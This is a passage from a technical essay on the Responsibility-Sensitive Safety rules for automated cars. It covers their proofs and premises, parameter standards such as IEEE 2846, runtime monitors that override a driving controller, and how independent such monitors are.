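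The guarantee needs a further argument for hidden road users, since nobody can respond to a car they cannot see. The 2017 paper uses a second induction, over the distance between two road users, to show that if everyone follows the rules on hidden traffic, they all behave as if they could see each other. In the base case, two road users 10 cm apart can certainly see each other. If two that are further apart cannot, a third must be between them. The third is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so the claim already holds for it and each of the outer two, and its proper behaviour towards both keeps them safe.

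As written, this proof is incomplete because it covers only views blocked by another road user, although the paper's first example of a blocked view is a building at a junction. The speed limits that RSS assumes for hidden traffic might cover that case, but the proof does not use them.

### What a computer has checked

Proofs on paper can contain mistakes, as the overlooked mid-braking collisions showed. When Hasuo surveyed the field in 2022, the mathematical proofs that RSS rules are correct had not been checked by computer. Researchers who had tried earlier concluded that no fully automatic tool suited the problem, and Hasuo recommended theorem provers that a person can guide, such as KeYmaera X.

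Strauss and Mitsch used that prover a year later. They modelled driving as a loop in which the cars choose accelerations that the rules allow, move for a while, and choose again. The proof depends on finding an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves. For two cars travelling the same way, with positions x_r and x_f, it is

x_r + v_r²/(2 b_min) ≤ x_f + v_f²/(2 b_max).

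The inequality means that if the rear car braked at b_min from now on and the front car braked at b_max, the rear car would stop behind the front one. It reduces the induction to a single condition that a computer can check.

Besides their result for the following distance, they proved that the distance for oncoming cars is safe and as short as possible, for a version of the rule in which both cars brake at the same minimum rate. Their theorem for cars travelling the same way lists 0 < b_min < b_max as a precondition, so anyone who enters values that break it can see that the theorem no longer applies.

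Strauss and Mitsch left the lateral distance for future work. A car has to stop before it can reverse along the road, but it can switch from drifting left to drifting right without a pause, so the argument for the following distance does not carry over directly. The 2017 paper omits its proof of the lateral formula on the grounds that it is straightforward. The lateral rule, which decides most questions about cutting in, is therefore less well supported than the following rule. Strauss and Mitsch also did not check the rules for junctions, pedestrians or hidden traffic.

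### Five premises

The proofs concern idealised cars that hold exact accelerations on a uniform road. Anyone who applies them to a real vehicle takes on five premises:

1. Perception reports every relevant road user, with the right position and speed.
2. The parameter values suit the vehicle and the road.
3. The AV's brakes deliver at least b_min.
4. Other road users stay within the assumed limits.
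5. The software does what the rules say.

If a premise fails, the proof no longer rules out a crash, though one may not happen. The earlier motorway example, with both cars at 30 m/s and a safe gap of 69.9 m, gives some idea of how widely the resulting danger varies.

The assumption about braking can fail on ice. Friction limits how hard a car can brake, and on a flat road the greatest deceleration is the coefficient of friction times 9.8 m/s². With a coefficient of 0.1, the AV can brake at only about 1 m/s², instead of the 4 m/s² used in the formula. This is less serious if the whole road is icy, because the car in front can't brake hard either. With both cars limited to 1 m/s², a gap of 27 m would be enough.

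Ice is most dangerous when it is uneven. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes on a cleared track through the snow while the AV behind it, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the AV at 1 m/s², the AV needs a gap of 421 m to avoid a collision. With a gap of 69.9 m, it hits the stopped car at about 95 km/h.

Slopes are a problem only in combination with another condition, such as low friction. On a 10% downhill gradient, gravity takes about 1 m/s² off a car's braking. If the AV applies the brake force that gives 4 m/s² on the flat, it slows at only 3 m/s² and needs a gap of about 100 m, even allowing for the front car's weaker braking. But b_min is a comfortable braking rate, so on a dry road the AV can brake harder to compensate. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, gravity cancels the entire friction force, so the car cannot slow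 down and no following distance is long enough.

Koopman and colleagues give an extreme example, in a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The front car slides down one side and up the other, then slides backwards into the AV that followed it down. The single-lane proof assumes that no car rolls backwards. The rule for oncoming cars would apply instead, but it requires the cars to be able to brake.

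Cornering also uses tyre grip. On a wet road where the tyres can provide 5 m/s² in total, a car that needs 3 m/s² to hold its line has 4 m/s² left for braking, because the two forces act at right angles. This equals b_min, so there is no margin.

Parameter values can be wrong even when road conditions are good. If the rule set uses a response time of 0.3 s but the AV takes 1 s to respond, the AV keeps a distance of 69.9 m when it needs 102.8 m. The error would not show up in the formula, because the calculation is correct for the response time entered.

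The premise about other people is the most likely to fail, but its failure is also the easiest for the AV to compensate for. Suppose the front car brakes at 12 m/s² instead of 8 m/s². If the AV brakes at exactly b_min, it hits the front car at about 44 km/h. If it brakes at 4.8 m/s², it stops in time. Hasuo excludes stranger events, such as a comet that stops the front car dead, arguing that nobody would hold the AV responsible. Koopman and colleagues mention a more realistic case, in which a boulder falls onto the road and the front car hits it. Even then, the AV could stop within its 69.9 m gap by braking at 7.7 m/s², which a car in good condition can do on a dry road. The AV can therefore compensate for many broken assumptions by braking harder than b_min, but only if the road provides enough grip.

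Perception errors range from minor to fatal. If perception overestimates the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the calculated safe gap is 3.8 m too short, and a developer can add a margin for errors of that size. A margin doesn't help with an undetected pedestrian, because the AV checks safety conditions only for objects it has detected. Since the theorem applies to the road as perceived, the car can meet every condition while driving towards the pedestrian.

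Mobileye's answer is redundancy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that their way of combining sensors can reach 10⁻⁹ fatal errors per hour with only about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving for validation, instead of 10⁹. The arithmetic is plausible. If two subsystems each make a dangerous mistake about once in 30,000 hours, and their mistakes are independent, both will make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation depends on that independence, and a pedestrian in an unusual costume, or in fog, may well cause both subsystems to fail together.

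Strauss and Mitsch partly address the premise about software, which tampering deliberately breaks. They translate a version of their model into Python and prove that the program can reach only states that the model allows. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, although real programs round numbers. They also generate a checker that compares a running controller with the model. In a simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun braking, and the checker raised an alarm at that step. The cars later collided, but a proper response at the time of the alarm would have prevented the collision.

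### Too many kinds of road

Koopman and colleagues find these premises problematic because driving conditions vary so much. They calculated safe gaps for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with different braking abilities. The gap is 1.4 m if the rear car can brake hard and the front car can brake only weakly, but 727 m if the rear car is on ice and there is no limit on how hard the front car can brake. A single set of values therefore has to be either unsafe on the worst roads or far too cautious on ordinary ones, where other drivers won't tolerate an AV that leaves a gap of most of a kilometre.

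They also don't want to put probabilities into the formula. Any sensor has a small probability of producing a run of wildly wrong readings, so a calculation based on distributions never yields a proof. They write that choosing a "worst case" that holds only most of the time "simply buries the problem".

The proposal divides the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which an AV is meant to drive, into many small regions called micro-ODDs, such as flat dry motorway or hills with patches of ice. Each region has its own limits on braking and friction, and RSS gives a provably safe distance within those limits. The uncertainty is then whether the AV has chosen the right region. It would choose using evidence such as temperature, maps and recent rain, and switch to one with cautious limits before reaching a bridge in near-freezing weather. If a ball rolled into the street, it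 would slow right down in case a child followed.

The proposal concedes a lot. The theorem becomes conditional on a judgement that can be wrong, and the authors admit that they might seem to be shuffling the uncertainty around. They reply that each region comes with a definite worst case, which engineers can reproduce on a test track. This seems to be a real gain, because a wrong choice of region is something a developer can look for and count. But it does little for ice that appears halfway through an emergency stop, which they single out as especially hard, and they left the mathematics of choosing between regions to future work. It also gives the rule set many more values for someone to approve. (Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the work, and one of its authors was an Intel engineer. The criticism came from people who wanted RSS to succeed.)

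Other variants alter the rules themselves. Hasuo mentions PURSS, which is designed to tolerate errors in perceived positions and in object recognition, and a related method for making a controller's specification robust to such errors. Another extension, RSS+, adjusts the balance between safety and other aims such as comfort and progress. A third allows swerving as well as braking as a proper response, so a shorter gap can count as safe. Tolerating errors helps when the perception system places a pedestrian slightly off her true position, but if it misses her entirely, the AV needs some sign that it has failed to detect something. Hasuo points to research that uses a neural network's confidence scores or looks for contradictions between different types of sensor.

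### Who chooses the numbers

Since RSS leaves its parameter values open, a critic can fairly object that "provably safe" means little until somebody supplies the numbers.

IEEE 2846, the standard on assumptions about other road users, settles only part of this. For each of a set of common scenarios, it lists the quantities that a safety model must bound. If the AV is following another vehicle, the model must assume a maximum braking rate for that vehicle. If a car is following the AV, the model must also assume a maximum acceleration, a minimum braking rate and a maximum response time for that car. The limits must describe "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate.

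The limits are symbols without values. Shortly before the standard was approved, IEEE (2022) also explained that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for a scenario. IEEE identified only two comparable assumptions in existing regulations. A UN rule on automated lane keeping treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German rule lets an AV assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². With the German figure for b_max, the gap in the motorway example rises from 69.9 m to 81 m.

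The IEEE standard is neutral between RSS and its rivals, and it covers only one of the five premises, the one about other people. Its working group excludes errors in perception and prediction from the scope and states that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

Setting the values from data is difficult. In *Extraction of Road Users’ Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used nearly three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. They treated each car in turn as the AV, found the moments that matched a scenario in the standard, and took the most extreme value observed as the limit.

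In 73 cases of cyclists beside a car, the highest sideways speed was zero, but a car's design should still allow for cyclists wobbling. For vehicles, the highest sideways acceleration was 1.18 m/s², about six times the 0.2 m/s² that Intel suggests. If a driver kept that up for a two-second response time and then braked sideways at Intel's 0.8 m/s², the car would move almost 6 m sideways, and an AV that allowed for this could hardly pass anyone. No driver would really hold a momentary peak for two seconds, but the two results still show that a limit taken from observed extremes can be far too low for rare road users and too high to be useful for common ones.

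Reviewing more literature does not settle the matter either. Maximum pedestrian speeds in the working group's review of published measurements range from 1.8 m/s, for people walking in a laboratory, to 12.4 m/s, for running, which is faster than almost anyone alive can run. Measurements can inform the decision about whether an AV should be ready for a sprinter at every crossing, but people must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

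The group has since issued a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, with methods for choosing values and checking them against a developer's safety targets. It has also amended the standard to add lane changes and more types of road user (IEEE 2846a-2025). IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale, the formal version would follow in the summer, and a July workshop would consider proposals for new work. The group then had eight voting members, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox but not Mobileye. In early December 2026, the catalogue entry from IEEE (2022) listed the 2022 standard as active, with the amendment attached and no new project under way.

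### Blame and harm

A more basic objection is that RSS is concerned with who is to blame for a crash, while people care about how many are hurt. Under the basic rule, the car in front may brake at up to b_max at any time, with or without a reason. An AV that braked hard at shadows would comply, and if a tailgating driver ran into it, that driver would be responsible. The fifth principle might oblige the AV to release its brakes once the driver behind had failed to respond, but by then it could be too late to prevent the crash. A fleet of such cars could therefore have a high injury rate without ever being to blame under RSS.

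Hasuo explains that manufacturers face unpredictable liability without a clear boundary of responsibility, and that RSS gives them that boundary. The principle that a compliant car is not responsible for a crash therefore serves a commercial purpose as well as safety. That doesn't make the principle wrong, and no driver, human or automated, can promise more than careful behaviour. But the commercial purpose is a reason to keep counting crashes regardless of fault, and not to accept a record of compliance as a substitute.

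The same dispute arose over *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, an essay by David Manheim on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. Manheim uses RSS to answer sceptics who think that nobody can prove anything useful about AI in the physical world. The bottom layer of his design is a small, formally verified operating-system core. Ordinary reliability engineering provides failure rates for the sensors. RSS defines safe driving, and simple, provable code restricts the machine-learned driver to commands that follow the rules.

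Manheim's essay originally said that if all cars followed RSS, they would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong. Manheim later changed "have" to "cause", so the claim no longer rules out crashes that the cars don't cause. The edit also added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, and events such as lightning strikes.

One commenter had objected to the original wording, arguing that a road may be more slippery than the car estimates, that the software may misread the road's layout, and that pedestrians don't follow RSS. The commenter was wrong to say that RSS ignores pedestrians, but right that the no-collision theorem holds only if they cooperate. Manheim replied that slippery roads belong to the traditional engineering analysis of failure rates. This is a good answer for worn brakes, which engineers can test, but a weaker one for patchy ice. The chance of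 meeting ice depends on where and when the car drives, and a car that meets it may need six times its usual gap.

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich objected on more general grounds. He argued that proving safety in an open world would require an exact measure of how much a system doesn't know, which he considers impossible. People keep inventing new ways to travel, and nobody can guarantee that a car's perception system will recognise them or predict how they move. Manheim accepted this as a general claim but denied that it rules out the narrower aim of building cars that do not cause accidents. Dietterich suggested the label "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning that safety is proved on condition that a stated list of assumptions holds. Progress would be measured by how far researchers can shrink the list. Manheim agreed and renamed the essay.

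## How a rule-based monitor overrides the controller

RSS protects a car from its own controller only if a failed safety condition changes what the brakes and steering do. The *RSS System Architecture Overview*, part of the documentation for Intel's open-source library, describes one design in which the safety monitor runs in parallel with planning and receives its own description of the road from the sensing stage. The monitor also sits between planning and the actuators, where it can alter the controller's commands. Engineers call this a doer-checker arrangement because the controller drives and the monitor checks each action before the car carries it out.

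### One control cycle

Take the motorway example again, with the AV driving at 30 m/s and the same parameter values. At the start of a cycle, the monitor has a list of nearby road users and a proposed command from the controller, which is to speed up at 1 m/s² and steer slightly left. The list contains three cars, all travelling at 30 m/s:

- Car A is 69.5 m ahead in the AV's lane.
- Car B is 10 m ahead in the lane to the left and has just drifted to within 70 cm of the AV's side.
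- Car C is 20 m behind in the AV's lane.

The monitor pairs the AV with each car in turn and applies formulas that depend on the pair's situation, such as following, oncoming or crossing at a junction. Intel leaves it to the developer to classify the situation, since building this into the library would force everyone to use the same kind of map.

For car A, the safe distance is 69.9 m, so the gap is 40 cm too short. The cars share a lane, so the lateral distance is also unsafe and the situation is dangerous. The gap was still long enough just before the situation became dangerous, so the proper response is to brake at 4 m/s² or more. For car B, the lateral distance was the last to become unsafe, so the AV must stop moving left. The gap to car C is far too short, but the AV is in front, so under the rules the driver behind must respond.

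The monitor then keeps the strictest response in each direction. The AV must brake at at least 4 m/s² and stay out of car B's way, but it may still move right.

Finally, the monitor replaces the controller's proposed acceleration with braking at 4 m/s² and cancels the steering to the left. If the controller had commanded braking at 6 m/s², the monitor would have let the command through, since the rule sets only a minimum.

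The monitor repeats its calculations in the next cycle. A slower car needs less room to stop, so if car A holds its speed, the gap is safe again once the AV has slowed by about 0.05 m/s. The controller then regains control of the throttle and brakes. If it commands acceleration again, the monitor may override it again a moment later.

Intel's library covers only the middle of this cycle. The developer has to write the software that prepares the input and enforces the limits, because both steps depend on the vehicle. Enforcement is easy to get wrong on a bend because the library expresses its limits in lane coordinates, in which a car that follows the curve has no sideways acceleration. If the developer applied "no movement to the left" directly to the steering on a left-hand bend, the car would run off the road.

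The library's lack of evasive manoeuvres, which mattered in the close cut-in, also limits its protection at junctions. If a car that should give way has room to stop but keeps going, the library doesn't require an AV with priority to brake.

### Warning, filtering, limiting and switching

Some monitors only report that a situation is dangerous and leave the response to the planner or a person, so the RSS proof applies only if the recipient acts in time. Intel's *FAQ* suggests a more useful version, in which the planner uses the RSS results to rate the manoeuvres it is considering. This can improve the plans, but it doesn't stop the planner from choosing a dangerous manoeuvre.

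A monitor can instead filter the planned trajectory, which is the path and speeds that the car intends to follow over the next few seconds. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes such a filter for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The filter compares each plan with a formal version of Chinese traffic law and calculates how close the plan comes to a violation. If a violation is likely, it repairs the plan with the smallest change it can. A second check covers the commands themselves, because some legal duties, such as switching on fog lights, do not appear in a trajectory. REDriver does not enforce RSS, but a developer could use RSS to filter plans in the same way. Looking several seconds ahead allows gentle corrections, but it makes the filter depend on predictions of what other road users will do. The basic RSS test needs only their present positions and speeds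 and some assumed limits on how they might move.

The monitor in the motorway example can limit commands by changing their timing as well as their size. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated cruise control that issues a command once a second. The paper's enforcer delays one request to accelerate by 0.29 seconds and later suppresses another. At 10.67 seconds, between two of the controller's commands, it inserts a command to slow down. It enforces a fixed gap of 10 m, which would be far too short for RSS at motorway speed. But acting between commands would be useful for RSS too, because a monitor that has to wait for the controller's next command uses up part of the response time.

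In the Simplex arrangement, the monitor switches to a different controller. A complex "advanced" controller normally drives, a simple "baseline" controller serves as backup, and a decision module chooses between them. Hasuo shows that RSS fits this design naturally, with the decision module testing the safety conditions and the baseline controller carrying out the proper responses. The module switches to the baseline controller when a condition is about to fail, and switches back once the condition holds with some margin or, in the simplest version, as soon as it holds again.

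With Simplex, the safety proof has to cover only the decision module and the baseline controller. An incomplete list of RSS rules is also useful, because the scenarios it covers keep their safety guarantee, while the advanced controller keeps driving as well as it can in the others.

Switching takes more control away from the advanced controller than limiting does. A command limiter can still let the controller brake harder than required or steer away from danger. After a Simplex switch, the car ignores all of the advanced controller's commands, including any good ones, and the baseline controller must do all the steering and braking.

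### The RSS library in the CARLA simulator

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, lets researchers try Intel's library without writing the software that the library lacks. According to CARLA's *RSS* documentation, the integration has two parts. RssSensor analyses the situation and calculates the response, and the optional RssRestrictor changes the throttle, brake and steering commands accordingly. With the restrictor off, the system only warns.

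The integration supports all features of version 4.2.0 of the library, including junctions, pedestrians and a check that keeps the car on the road. But the simulator gives RssSensor the true positions and speeds of everything nearby, so experiments with it test the rules under perfect perception.

The restrictor also enforces the rules only roughly. RSS specifies accelerations, but CARLA accepts only throttle, brake and steering values, whose effects depend on the vehicle's mass and brakes. To stop sideways movement, the restrictor steers back towards the direction of the lane, a method that CARLA's source documentation calls "only a very rough solution". The developers suggest that a real vehicle could instead adapt its planned trajectory to the limits and use a control loop running more than a thousand times a second to stay within them.

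### An enforcer tested on agents trained to crash

How much an override helps depends on how badly the controller drives. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of driving agent. One was trained with rewards for speed and penalties for collisions, and the other, an adversarial agent, was rewarded for colliding.

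The enforcer checks the road once or twice a second and can replace the agent's chosen action, for example "faster" with "slower". The team wrote the enforcer's rules in Asmeta, a set of tools for modelling systems as rules of the form "if this condition holds, make this change". Before the driving tests, they used a model checker to prove that the rules work as written, including that the next action is to slow down whenever the gap is no longer than the RSS distance. The proof shows that the enforcer gives the right order, but not that it always does so early enough to prevent a crash.

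The experiment covered 24 configurations, each run 50 times for up to 100 simulated seconds. The cars crashed in 210 of 400 runs without the enforcer and in one of 800 runs with it.

Most of that improvement comes from the adversarial agent, which crashed in all 200 of its runs without the enforcer. The ordinary agent crashed in only 10 of 200 runs without the enforcer, all on a three-lane road, and never crashed with it. The adversarial runs are a good stress test because they show that the override works without the controller's cooperation. The ordinary agent's results are a better guide to what a developer might gain, although even that agent drives much worse than a modern AV.

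The only crash under enforcement happened because the simulator reported just the four nearest vehicles ahead. A car in the AV's own lane was missing from the list until the AV overtook a vehicle in another lane. With one decision per second, the enforcer then reacted too late. With two decisions per second, the same setup produced no crashes in its original 50 runs or in 50 more.

On a single-lane road, the team compared three rules. The strictest brakes whenever the gap is shorter than the AV would need at its top speed behind a stationary car. Another uses the ordinary RSS distance. The last adds an instruction to speed up when the gap is more than 70% longer than RSS requires. The results with one decision a second were:

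| Rule | Ordinary agent: distance | Decisions changed | Adversarial agent: distance | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 0.97 km | – | 0.08 km | – |
| Worst-case distance | 0.08 km | 15% | 1.34 km | 63% |
| RSS distance | 0.89 km | 21% | 1.47 km | 51% |
| RSS distance, plus speeding up | 1.44 km | 40% | 1.47 km | 51% |

The strict rule only partly explains the drop in distance from 0.97 km to 0.08 km. The ordinary agent tends to slow to a stop when it sees no car ahead, and the enforcer does nothing in that situation. The strict rule makes the AV fall behind sooner, so the agent stops sooner. The adversarial agent, which always tries to go faster, covers 1.34 km under the same rule.

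The instruction to speed up goes beyond RSS, which only restricts a car. Speeding up shortens the trip, but an enforcer that changes 40% of an ordinary agent's decisions is doing much of the driving. The enforcer can also do more damage if its rules are wrong, because it can accelerate a car that the controller wanted to slow down.

The enforcer added at most about six seconds of computing time to a run of 200 decisions, or 30 milliseconds per decision. That is acceptable for a car that decides twice a second, but it would use up a tenth of a 0.3-second response time.

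### Preparing for a loss of braking

An override works only if the brakes respond. *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2026) addresses cars that may lose the ability to brake, steer or accelerate because another safety device shuts something down, such as a battery management system that disconnects the power when a cell overheats. Ordinary RSS would still assume that the car can brake at b_min.

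The monitor, called the Safety Enforcement Unit, reads the messages on the vehicle's internal network and checks whether the RSS distances are safe. It also checks that data arrive on time, because a gap calculated from an old object list may no longer exist. If either check fails, the unit sends messages that override the actuators.

The method adds a forecast of how long the brakes will keep working. A car travelling at speed v with T seconds of braking left can stop in time at a deceleration of b_min only if v/b_min is no greater than T. Otherwise it must brake at v/T. At 30 m/s with b_min at 4 m/s², a normal stop takes 7.5 seconds. With five seconds of braking left, the car must brake at 6 m/s², which is hard but possible. With one second left, it would need 30 m/s², which no ordinary car can achieve, so the method calls for an evasive manoeuvre if one is available. Braking at 8 m/s²,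 a car can stop within one second only from 29 km/h or less.

In the CARLA simulator, Hoffmann and colleagues compared ordinary RSS with a version that received a forecast of a battery fault one second before the power shut down. Under ordinary RSS, the car began to overtake, lost power and stopped outside its lane, and it stopped only because the simulated shutdown locked its wheels. With the forecast, the car abandoned the overtake and stopped in its lane before the shutdown. The test therefore shows the benefit of abandoning an overtake in time, but not what happens to a car that rolls on without brakes.

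In a second simulation, the fault appeared during an overtake, with another car approaching at 17 m/s. The AV got back into its lane when the warning came 1.5 seconds into the manoeuvre. When the warning came after two seconds, it no longer had time to return, but both cars stopped without colliding. The team also extended the RSS induction proof to cover predicted failures, assuming that every other car follows RSS. They left pedestrians and human drivers to future work.

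On an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer that also handles vision in the team's prototype vehicle, the unit took an average of 0.29 milliseconds to update the data and check all the conditions. That is about 0.3% of the 100-millisecond response time, and the team puts the load at under 1% of the computer's processing capacity. However, the figure is an average over 2,000 cycles, and safety has to be judged on the slowest case. The response time also has to cover perception and the brakes, which take much longer than the check.

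### What an override costs

Even a correct override can be harsh. Hasuo notes that proper responses may sacrifice comfort and fuel efficiency, since they are designed only to avoid a collision. An unnecessary override can also risk a rear-end collision, because the basic rules require the AV to brake for the car in front without first checking whether the driver behind can stop.

Suppose the AV is travelling at 30 m/s and another car follows 30 m behind at the same speed. The driver behind takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the monitor makes the AV brake at 8 m/s², the car behind hits it at a relative speed of 58 km/h. If the AV brakes at b_min, here 4 m/s², the gap never falls below 14 m. A monitor that applies b_min is therefore much safer for a car following closely than one that goes straight to emergency braking.

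Hoffmann and colleagues point out that full braking is a legal response, because under RSS a tailgater who hit the braking car would be responsible for the crash. They avoid full braking where they can, because their forecasts will sometimes be wrong and each false alarm would stop the car abruptly.

A monitor can also steer to avoid a collision. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares its own method with a brake-only safeguard based on RSS and with one that can also change lanes. The lane-changing safeguard avoids some hard braking, but its check is more complicated because it has to make sure that a vehicle approaching in the new lane won't hit the AV.

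### Acting earlier

Many overrides would be unnecessary if the controller slowed the car sooner. Suppose an AV at 32 m/s is closing in on a car at 30 m/s. With the usual parameter values, the safe distance is 86 m. If the controller does nothing before the gap shrinks to that distance, the monitor must brake at 4 m/s². The controller could avoid this by slowing at only about 0.25 m/s² as the gap approaches 86 m, which most passengers would hardly notice. This is enough because each 1 m/s of speed lost shortens the safe distance by more than 8 m.

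RSS acts earlier than conventional emergency braking systems, which often use time to collision (the gap divided by the speed at which it is shrinking). Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) describes a car that follows another at 36 km/h and gains on it by 1 cm per second. A system that brakes when the time to collision falls to two seconds would wait until the cars were 2 cm apart. *Vision Zero* proposes using RSS distances to brake human-driven cars well before that point.

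If everyone stays within the limits RSS assumes, its proof shows that braking at the boundary is early enough. In a set of research slides, Jha (2023) nevertheless groups RSS with time to collision and Nvidia's Safety Force Field as methods that don't reduce risk proactively and often act too late to avoid an accident. This criticism can't be right about RSS under the proof's assumptions, but it has more force when somebody breaks the limits or perception detects a road user late.

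RSS+, which Fabian Oboril and Kay-Ulrich Scholl of Intel published in 2021, is meant to reduce risk before a safety condition fails. In a related patent application, *Proactive Vehicle Safety System*, Oboril and Buerkle (2021) propose calculating safe ranges of speed and acceleration for each stretch of road, using information about that stretch and the ones ahead. A car could then slow down for a difficult section before any other road user came too close.

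A car that acts on every possible danger may drive too conservatively. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which presents a motion planner based on an extended version of RSS, warns that RSS+ can have this effect. Choosing parameter values involves the same trade-off, but here the developer must also decide how likely a danger must be before the car responds.

### RSS on public roads

Developers have used RSS on public roads, but the documented example uses it inside the planner rather than as a separate monitor. *RoboCar* (2024) describes a research vehicle whose motion planner calculates RSS safe distances. The car completed a loop in public traffic in Luxembourg City's Kirchberg district, driving itself most of the way.

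Baidu's open-source Apollo software also has RSS in its planning module, where, according to Intel, it supplies extra information. Baidu's robotaxis may run different software.

*Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users* (Gassmann, Dey and colleagues, 2022) presents a separate monitor designed by Intel researchers, in which RSS checks the planner from a second computing channel. The work was part of a research project that included a demonstrator for a test area in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The slides describe the architecture and the plan for a demonstrator, but do not report drives in which the monitor overrode the controller.

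In a fact sheet, Mobileye, the company that invented RSS, describes it as a layer that is separate from the AI that makes driving decisions and can reject unsafe actions. This is Mobileye's clearest statement of the design, but it does not identify a vehicle on the road that uses it.

None of these documents shows that any car on public roads has run RSS as a separate monitor that could override its controller. Such a car may well exist, since companies publish little about the internal design of their vehicles. Keeping the monitor separate matters for safety because a fault that makes a planner ignore danger can also disable an RSS check inside that planner. So far, the published evidence on how many crashes an RSS override prevents comes from simulators.

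## What makes a monitor independent

A safety monitor protects a car only if it keeps working when the controller fails. Running the monitor as a separate program helps, but the two programs can still share a computer, a sensor or a mistaken assumption, and any of these can make both fail at once. So a monitor can be independent of the controller in some ways but not others.

| Kind of independence | What the monitor has to itself | What can still make both fail |
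|---|---|---|
| Code | Its software | Mud on a camera that both rely on |
| Hardware | Its computer and power supply | The same bug on both computers |
| Sensors | Its cameras, radar or lidar | Weather that blinds both sets |
| Development team | The people who write and test it | An error in a specification that both teams follow |
| Update channel | The route by which new software reaches it | A fault present from the start |
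| Statistical failure behaviour | The occasions on which it fails | Only coincidence |

(Lidar is a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.)

An engineer can check most of these by looking at the design. Statistical independence, however, is a claim about results. It means that the chance of both systems failing together equals the product of their separate chances of failing. Separate code, hardware and sensors make this more plausible but don't guarantee it.

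The monitor that Hoffmann and colleagues built, for example, has its own code, but in their prototype it runs on a computer that also handles vision. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that duplicate computers can make up for a random fault in one of them, but that copies of a system all contain the same errors in the algorithm. GPS and inertial navigation make a better pair because they work out a vehicle's position in different ways. A separate update channel stops one faulty release from changing the controller and the monitor at the same time, and makes it harder to tamper with both.

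Sensors can cover the same area without being independent. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) describes the traditional design, which merges camera, radar and lidar data into one model of the surroundings. The software relies on data from all the sensors, so mud on one lens may make the whole model unreliable. Weast prefers two subsystems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, each good enough to drive the car without the other.

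### A monitor that reads the controller's object list

An RSS monitor needs the positions and speeds of other road users, and the easiest source is the perception system the controller already uses. A monitor that relies on this system has no information that the controller lacks, even if it has its own code, processor and development team.

Suppose an AV is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing in the road. With the parameter values from the motorway example, it needs 35 m to stop in the worst case. If perception has put her on the object list but the planner wrongly predicts that she will move away, the monitor brakes when she is 35 m ahead. If perception has not detected her, the monitor has no distance to check, and it approves the command to continue at 15 m/s until the car hits her. The one crash under Bombarda and colleagues' enforcer had a similar cause.

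Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control, all with public investigation reports. In three of them, the system failed to detect a truck, a white semi-trailer or a roadside crash cushion in its path. In the fourth, it reclassified a pedestrian and then ignored them. These errors did not necessarily cause the crashes, but an RSS monitor that used the same object list would probably not have intervened in any of them.

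Mobileye relies on RSS to eliminate errors in driving policy and deals with perception errors separately, mainly through redundancy. This division is reasonable, but it means that the RSS proof covers driving policy, which is not where these four vehicles failed. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), researchers from Intel and Mobileye wrote that comprehensive safety solutions for perception were still missing.

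### Multiplying failure rates

Mobileye's calculation for redundant perception assumes that the subsystems fail independently, and even a small overlap in their failures can invalidate the result. In Weast's version, each subsystem makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, so both should do so together once in 100 million hours, ten times his target of ten million.

Suppose, however, that 1% of the camera subsystem's dangerous errors occur in conditions, such as a blizzard, that also make the radar and lidar subsystem fail. Both subsystems then fail together once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as Weast calculates. To meet his target, a developer would have to show that this share is at most 0.1%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 camera errors with no joint failure, or 30 million hours of driving, which is as long as testing the complete system directly.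 Multiplying the two subsystems' error rates therefore reduces the testing needed only if the developer has some other reason to believe that their errors are independent, for example that different physical effects disturb the two sets of sensors.

Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, apply the same reasoning to a monitor in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. They describe a primary system that estimates something, such as where the lane is, a guardian that checks the estimate, and a fallback that supplies another estimate if the guardian rejects the first. If each fails independently with probability ε, the combination fails with probability at most about 3ε², because at least two of the three have to fail together. If ε is one in 1,000, that is three in a million. But if the guardian relies on the primary system's data and repeats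 its mistakes, the combination can fail about as often as the primary system does alone.

### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Giving the monitor its own perception seems the obvious remedy. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, considered this and concluded that it would not work. They want a small trusted base, meaning the part of a system on which safety depends, so that everything outside it can fail without putting anyone in danger. A monitor can serve as a trusted base for a car only if it has three properties:

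- It is verifiable, which means small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- It is tolerant, which means that it intervenes only when the controller's action would be dangerous.
- It is sensitive, which means that it prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions and does not merely soften them.

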